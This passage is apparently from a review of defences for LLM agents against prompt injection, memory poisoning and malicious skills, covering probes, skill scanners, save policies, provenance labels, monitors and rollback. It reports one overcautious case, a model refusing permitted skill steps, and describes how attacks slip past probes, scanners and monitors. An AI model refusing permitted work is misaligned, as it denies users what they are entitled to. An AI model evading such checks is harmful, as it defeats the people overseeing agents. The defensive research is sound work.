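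A detector's high score may also reflect something other than the injection. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, built a classifier that used only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the prompt and tool outputs, without the model's internal state. Its AUROC on the standard AgentDojo test was still 0.91 to 0.98, because injections in that benchmark appear at predictable points and usually make a tool output longer. Testing on new data does not reveal this shortcut if the new data has the same patterns.

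Kale and Vishwanath then trained probes on six open models using Dong and colleagues' method and compared each attack with three kinds of closely matched harmless cases. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A look-alike has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. A harmless instruction is addressed to a person, for example asking them to bring a laptop to a workshop. Kale and Vishwanath also trained improved probes by adding clean twins and look-alikes to the training data as examples of harmless text. The table gives the median share of each kind of text that the probes flagged at their default threshold.

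| Text | Standard probe, familiar apps | Improved probe, familiar apps | Standard probe, new apps | Improved probe, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The standard probes flagged most of the harmless cases. They still detected part of the injection, since they ranked attacks above their clean twins with a median AUROC of about 0.9. The improved probes raised far fewer false alarms but missed many more plain-text attacks in applications they had not seen. Part of the improvement came from a better classifier, which flagged 59 per cent of clean twins in familiar applications when trained on the original data.

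Kale and Vishwanath set a stricter threshold, closer to how a company would use a probe, that flagged 1 per cent of normal tool outputs in the training applications. In those applications, the improved probes caught 95 per cent of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79 per cent for the standard probes. In new applications, the improved probes caught 82 per cent and the standard probes 80 per cent. A probe is usually only a first filter, which passes suspicious text to another model for a slower check. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

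All three studies trained and tested their probes on injected instructions. No one has yet tested whether a probe can recognise a false statement that contains no instruction, and the results on MPBench suggest that this would be much harder.

### Training models to resist injection

A model can detect an injection internally and still follow it. Dong and colleagues repeatedly rewrote attacks until they fooled the agent, and the probes still detected them with an AUROC above 0.99. They also tested two Qwen models before post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Probes on these earlier versions scored 0.964 and 0.945, so the signal was present before any safety training. In the finished models, that signal did not reliably lead to a safe action.

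Dong and colleagues used software that began the model's reasoning with a short reminder about injections when the probe's score was high. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, the attack success rate fell from 34.6 per cent to zero with Qwen3.5-27B and from 47.2 to 2.9 per cent with Qwen3-8B.

Safety training can build a similar response into the model itself, as it may have done in Claude Sonnet 4.6. With no added defence, Claude saved far fewer of the sleeper memories meant to change an agent's actions than the other five models. Its replies were also more likely to mention the attack. When an attack of this kind led to no saved memory, Claude explicitly refused 61.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent for GPT-5.5. The other models mostly answered the user's question without mentioning the attack.

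Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that safety training explains Claude's resistance, but they did not compare versions of the model with and without that training. The surrounding software also matters, because Claude saved these memories much more often in a setup modelled on ChatGPT. Even in its own setup, Claude saved most of the false memories about the user's preferences, beliefs and personal details. Its training may therefore have made it better at recognising overtly dangerous requests than plausible false details, much like the detectors on MPBench.

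Trained caution is harder to apply to skills. In the Skill-Inject tests, it led Claude Opus 4.5 to refuse permitted steps along with prohibited ones.

### Scanning skills before installation

Skill scanners check a skill before a user installs it. *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes the methods they combine. Fixed rules flag risky text patterns, unexpected file types and excessive size. Some scanners also compare files with known malware, or trace how data moves through a script to see whether a password could reach an outside server. Many add a guard model, an LLM that reads the skill and judges whether it is safe. Trail of Bits defeated the scanners on ClawHub and skills.sh, as well as one from Cisco, in most cases with less than an hour's work.

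Legitimate skills can also look dangerous. Anthropic's official skills for Office files include a script that loads extra compiled code into another program, as malware does. The script probably does this so that the office software can run inside a restricted environment. A rule that always blocked this behaviour would also block Anthropic's skills.

A trained classifier can learn such distinctions from examples. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScreen*, adapted a 2-billion-parameter model that judges whether one text supports another. It reads a SKILL.md file followed by the sentence "This AI agent skill is malicious" and produces three raw scores: *y* if the file supports the sentence, *n* if it contradicts it, and *u* if it does neither. The final score is

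*s* = e^*y* / (e^*y* + e^*n* + e^*u*)

The default rule flags a skill if *s* is at least 0.5. The researchers trained the model on about 7,000 labelled skills. They tested it separately on attacks with structures that were absent from the training data and on skills from entirely new collections.

| Method | New attack structures: caught | False alarms | New collections: caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
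| SkillSpector (fixed rules) | 10.5% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 65.9% | 2.9% | 28.8% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72.1% | 0.7% | 42.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with eight examples | 87.9% | 2.5% | 60.4% | 2.2% |
| SkillScreen | 95.6% | 3.3% | 97.3% | 36.0% |

SkillSpector, NVIDIA's rule-based scanner, missed almost nine in ten malicious skills, which fits the low detection rate of NVIDIA's scanner on ClawHub.

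SkillScreen detected new attacks well but often flagged harmless skills from unfamiliar collections. One of these collections consists of 90 harmless and 90 malicious skills built from the same template, with only the commands changed. For example, a harmless version checks free disk space where a malicious one deletes files. SkillScreen flagged all 180. GPT-5.5 flagged none of the harmless ones, so the commands contained enough information to recognise them, but SkillScreen had apparently learned to rely on other features of the text.

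Estimates of the malicious share of public skills range from under 0.2 per cent to more than 10 per cent. At 0.3 per cent, the share from ClawHub's automated review in May 2026, a registry of 50,000 skills would contain 150 malicious ones. With the error rates from the first test, SkillScreen would catch 143 and raise about 1,650 false alarms, so one flag in 12 would be right. With the rates from the second test, it would catch 146 and raise about 18,000 false alarms.

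A developer might have GPT-5.5 review the skills that SkillScreen flags, and treat a skill as malicious only if both methods flag it. This would remove most of the false alarms, but Huang and colleagues found that the two methods together would catch only 42.7 per cent of malicious skills from new collections, because GPT-5.5 would clear most of the others.

SkillScreen also reads only SKILL.md, although the harmful code may be in a separate script. On 200 malicious skills, its default rule caught 96.6 per cent in their original form, but 67.5 per cent when the commands were moved to a script and the text was made neutral. A version that also reads the supporting files caught 99.0 per cent, with 0.33 per cent false alarms. That result comes from a single training run on one familiar collection, so it does not show how well this version would work on a new registry.

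A defence that reads every file in a skill can still miss harm that depends on facts outside the skill, such as who owns the server that a backup step copies files to.

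## Defences that limit what injected text can do

A false note does little harm if the agent never saves it, or if the software does not let it trigger an action. These restrictions work even if the attack goes undetected, but they also apply to legitimate notes from the same sources, which makes the agent less useful.

### Rules for what the agent may save

Dash and colleagues recommend a save policy that lists what the agent may store, instead of telling it to keep anything important. A triage agent's policy might allow only analysts' corrections and confirmed maintenance schedules. That policy would exclude a stranger's email about nightly maintenance on host X, but it would also exclude a genuine email that nobody had confirmed. Dash and colleagues did not test such a policy.

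Torres and colleagues tested a check between the decision to save an entry and the memory store. Their defence, AM-Sentry, has an LLM judge assess each entry under one of three policies. The basic policy asks only whether the entry will be useful. The middle policy has the judge score four properties and then applies fixed formulas:

*U* = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r*

*V* = *t*(1 − *o*)

Here *u* is the entry's usefulness and *r* is its reliability. The type *t* runs from 0 for a fact to 1 for an instruction, and the origin *o* runs from 0 for an unknown source to 1 for the user. The software saves the entry if *U* is above 0.4 and *V* is below 0.6. For a fact, *t* is 0, so *V* is 0 whoever sent it. A false fact that seems essential but comes from an unreliable sender has a *U* of 0.6, so the software saves it.

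The strict policy uses a seven-point checklist that covers the entry's source, its potential for harm and any conflict with other memories. A second judge then looks for signs that injected text has manipulated the first judge.

Torres and colleagues tested the policies on the politely worded version of their email and calendar attacks, which was the hardest to detect. The strict policy admitted 15 per cent of the poisoned entries on average across GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It admitted 77 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B, which struggled with the checklist. The middle policy admitted at least 70 per cent with GPT and Gemini.

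AM-Sentry can also screen entries when the agent retrieves them. It drops irrelevant entries, instructions from untrusted sources, and outside claims that nobody can verify. With this screen and the strict policy, the attacks succeeded from start to finish less than 12 per cent of the time on average against the three stronger models, and 20 per cent against Llama.

The defence made agents only slightly less useful in a simulated working week of 32 emails and invitations. With the memory system A-Mem, the score for how closely answers matched a reference fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models, and the agents generally chose tools as accurately as before. ExpeL lost more as the policies became stricter. The loss could be larger in real use, where more true statements may look suspicious. Torres and colleagues chose the formulas' weights by intuition and did not test the defence against attackers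 who knew about it.

### Labels that limit an entry's authority

A provenance label lets the software treat a stranger's claim differently from the user's. The label has to survive rewriting, because agents seldom store a web page word for word. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how an agent can hide a claim's origin by summarising it, because the new note looks like the agent's own. The paper proposes that trusted software assign the label and pass it on to every note derived from the source.

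*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly bases an entry's authority on the platform's records and ignores the entry's wording. *MemLineage* (2026) adds a cryptographic signature to each entry and a graph showing which entries the model derived from which, so that the software can refuse a sensitive action that traces back to an untrusted entry.

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of such labels. Six models each acted as a back-office assistant for invented companies, handling payment accounts, billing contacts and report recipients over 60 simulated sessions, repeated five times. Each run included 30 planted items in outside documents. In one condition, the model saw each entry's label but could ignore it. In another, the software also required the user's confirmation before an untrusted entry could affect an action such as a payment.

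The attack columns below show the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action. The other columns show the share of requests the agent completed correctly without involving the user in runs with no attacker.

| Model | Attack: no defence | Attack: labels shown | Attack: labels enforced | Unaided: no defence | Unaided: labels shown | Unaided: labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
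| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Trust labels without enforcement work only if the model follows them. Every model chose the trusted entry when it had both trusted and untrusted ones. When an action required a detail that only untrusted entries supplied, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used those entries, but Terra used them in 145 of 214 cases and Llama in 347 of 349.

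Enforcement reduced unaided completion by 3 to 14 points. Each genuine fact from outside required one exchange with the user, and the software then stored it as the user's own statement. For four models, labels without enforcement reduced unaided completion even more, because the software merged entries on the same subject and gave the merged entry the lowest trust level. The user's own answer could then become untrusted and expire, so the agent had to ask again. The enforced version avoided this by never merging trusted entries with untrusted ones.

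In both versions, untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions. This limits how long a planted note can remain in memory until a suitable request triggers it, but it also deletes correct information, such as a supplier's real address. When Motwani applied expiry only to text copied word for word from tools, it had no effect on attacks, because the agents' own notes about that text remained.

The attacks that still succeeded on Llama all needed the simulated user to approve a confirmation request. The user approved one bad request in ten. When the user approved half, the success rate rose to 15 per cent, and when the user approved none, it fell to zero. The planted texts were simple and not adapted to the defence, so a determined attacker might do better.

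Some systems rank untrusted entries lower but let the agent use them freely if it retrieves them. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) found that this can make an untrusted entry impossible to retrieve whenever a moderately similar trusted one exists. Suppose the score is half similarity and half trust, with a trust value of 1 for the analyst and 0.2 for an outside email. In the earlier similarity example, the maintenance note would score 0.545 if it came from an email, while the analyst's preference for short reports, which is almost unrelated to the query, would score 0.565. The ranking can therefore keep out true notes along with false ones, and a test that reports only attack success won't show this loss.

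### Monitoring memory reads

A company might instead let the agent act freely and raise an alarm when the agent reads a memory and then does something risky. Leong (2026) tested this idea in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, using attacks in which a planted memory makes an agent send information to the attacker.

If the attacker's address is available only through a memory tool, the agent has to call that tool before it can send anything there. Leong found no exceptions in 289 successful attacks of this kind. But when the software loads memory automatically, as Hermes does, the agent makes no such call. A monitor limited to the agent's tool calls can then detect the message being sent, but not that the address came from a memory.

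The alarm is also unreliable when the memory read is visible, because looking up a colleague's address and then writing to them produces the same sequence as an attack. Across 13 models, 24.7 to 57.6 per cent of harmless sessions triggered the alarm. If 1 per cent of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85 per cent of alarms would be correct. A check on the recipient flagged all 129 legitimate emails to people outside the company, and combining it with the alarm still flagged 45 per cent. Leong recommended the alarm as a preliminary filter in an earlier version of the paper but later withdrew that advice.

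Developers can fix the blind spot by having the software log every entry it loads, and existing logging standards have a record type for this. The log would help an investigator find which sessions a bad entry reached, but it would not make the alarm more accurate, because harmless sessions would still look the same.

### Isolating tool outputs

An agent can also use outside text without putting all of it in the main context. In *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the main agent starts a separate worker for each tool call. The worker reads the raw output, such as a web page or email, so the main agent never sees it. The worker returns only the requested values in a fixed format, which ordinary code checks.

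This helps because injected text otherwise stays in the context for the rest of the run. On four-step AgentDojo tasks, an undefended agent followed 60.5 per cent of injections that arrived at the first step and 15.4 per cent of those that arrived at the second.

Isolation alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.19 per cent. The full system, which also checks the workers' tool calls and removes suspicious text, had a rate of 0.78 per cent on AgentDojo and 4.25 per cent on a second benchmark, ASB. When there was no attack, it completed 64.4 per cent of tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent's 63.5 per cent.

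The format check does not verify that a value is true. If the triage agent asks a worker for a host's purpose, "nightly maintenance" is a valid answer even when the page it came from is false. Isolation also does not suit skills, because their instructions must reach the main agent to be useful.

### Recovering from a poisoned entry

Deleting a bad entry leaves behind any summaries and notes that the agent derived from it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore treats a rollback as complete only for the derived text that someone has found. Provenance labels make this text easier to find if the agent kept them when it wrote the summaries and notes.

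Cleaning up can also destroy useful memories. When Chen and colleagues asked agents to repair their poisoned memories, the larger problem was the loss of legitimate entries, ahead of failure to remove the malicious content. PurgeBench, a benchmark described in *memorywire* (2026), scores recovery on both:

*RC* = [2*ER* · *UR* / (*ER* + *UR*)] × *RR*

*ER* is the share of poison removed, *UR* the share of useful memory kept, and *RR* the resistance to the poison coming back. Deleting everything and doing nothing both score zero. A set of content detectors scored 0.036 out of 1 because the planted facts looked ordinary. Provenance records were the most effective recovery aid tested.

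A company can instead restore the whole memory from a backup. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) found that this worked against all eight attacks tested when the agent could not access the backups. It failed when the agent could access the backups and the attack destroyed them too. Every successful restore also erased the one legitimate update the researchers had made since the backup.

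A rollback does not undo actions the agent has already taken. If a false note led the triage agent to close alerts, someone still has to reopen them, and finding them requires a record of which runs loaded the note.

### Versions, permissions and approval for skills

A user's approval of a skill stays in force when the skill's text changes. Li and colleagues propose tying the approval to a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the skill's files. Any edit changes the hash, so the software would have to ask for approval again. This would interrupt users at every update. Li and colleagues suggest asking only after substantial changes, but one added sentence can do harm.

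A publisher's signature makes it harder to impersonate a known author, but it does not show what the skill will do. A signature or hash also does not cover a page that the skill fetches while running. In AIR's test with 26,000 agents, the harmful instructions came from such a page and the skill's own files never changed. Authors can close a similar gap with little effort by specifying exact versions of outside packages. The format also has no way to recall installed copies of a skill after a marketplace removes it.

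Permissions limit the damage from a skill that passes these checks. Li and colleagues propose that each skill declare the files and network addresses it needs, and that a sandbox block the rest. A triage skill could then read logs but not upload them. However, skill authors would have to list every requirement, and some legitimate skills need broad access to a user's documents.

The software can ask the user to approve actions that permissions allow but that may still be harmful, such as deleting files or sending data outside the company. If it asks too often, people approve everything without reading. Li and colleagues note that this happened with early versions of Android. They give no measurements for any of these proposals.

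### Skills an agent writes itself

An agent that turns its own runs into skills needs a stricter check than Hermes's, which accepts any step that ran without an error. Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Learning by Doing*, describe one at their company, Zep:

1. The service records each run and its outcome. A success counts as evidence only if a registered outside checker, such as a test suite or an authorised person, confirms it.
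2. A model drafts a skill and cites the recorded events that support each part.
3. Scanners reject drafts that contain private data or instructions taken from tool outputs, and another model checks the draft against its evidence.
4. The service admits the skill automatically or waits for a person to approve it, depending on the customer's settings.

Every version remains available, so a person can restore an earlier one. If someone deletes a source run, the service immediately disables every skill that cites it.

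Skills made this way from a stronger model's runs raised the pass rates of three weaker models by 4.5 to 18.8 points on the same tasks. Requiring a confirmed success limits the benefit on tasks the stronger model never solved. In a set of banking tasks, the pass rate on those rose by only 0.6 points. The checks also missed at least one accidental error, in which the service merged two procedures with opposite rules and kept only one of the rules.

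Chalef and colleagues did not test the process against attacks. Its main weakness may be that a successful run can still contain a harmful step. The service ranks skills partly by a weight:

*w* = (*k* · *n*/(*n* + 1) + *s*) / (*k* + *t*)

Here *n* is the number of independent tasks supporting the skill, *s* is the number of successes in *t* confirmed uses, and *k* is a constant that sets how much the original evidence counts. With *k* = 4 and one supporting task, a new skill has a weight of 0.5. If it then succeeds in all six of six confirmed uses, its weight rises to 0.8. A skill that completes the user's task but also sends the result to a stranger would gain weight in the same way, unless a scanner or a person noticed the extra step.

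### A rule for the triage agent

These measures suggest letting the triage agent use memories as context but requiring a fresh log search before it closes an alert. The software would reject a call to close an alert unless the agent had searched that host's logs during the current run, covering a fixed period around the alert. It would check its own record of tool calls, so nothing written in memory could count as a search.

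| Failure | With the rule |
|---|---|
| The maintenance note leads the agent to close the alert without a search | Prevented |
| A forged memory says that an earlier session searched the logs | Prevented |
| A note about the user's impatience shortens the search | Prevented, because the rule fixes the period |
| The search finds nothing and the agent assumes the alert is harmless | Remains |
| The agent finds the outside login and takes it for a contractor's | Remains |
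| A skill defines "malicious" too narrowly | Remains |
| The agent applies a true memory to the wrong event | Remains |

In the invented replay test, the rule could recover the 0.40 of lost probability that came from missing evidence, but not the 0.30 that came from reading the same evidence differently. It would also remove the note's main benefit of saving searches on nights with real maintenance.

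Searches that return nothing need a separate rule, because one agent design in the study by Tsegai and colleagues dismissed nearly every attack alert after such a search. The software could send these alerts to an analyst, though this would add to the analyst's workload.

A true memory is harder to guard against. Suppose an analyst correctly records that the IT department maintains host X on Sunday nights, and an intruder creates an administrator account there at 02:10 on a Sunday. The memory comes from a trusted source and has not expired. The agent searches the logs and finds the outside login, but attributes it to the maintenance team.

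Checking provenance cannot help here because the source is sound. The analyst could limit the entry, as boundary-aware skills do, by recording that maintenance staff log in only from company addresses. The software could also require a matching change ticket before the agent closes any alert about a new administrator account. An intruder using a maintenance worker's computer during an approved change could still meet both conditions, so the company may want a person to review every such alert on a payroll server.
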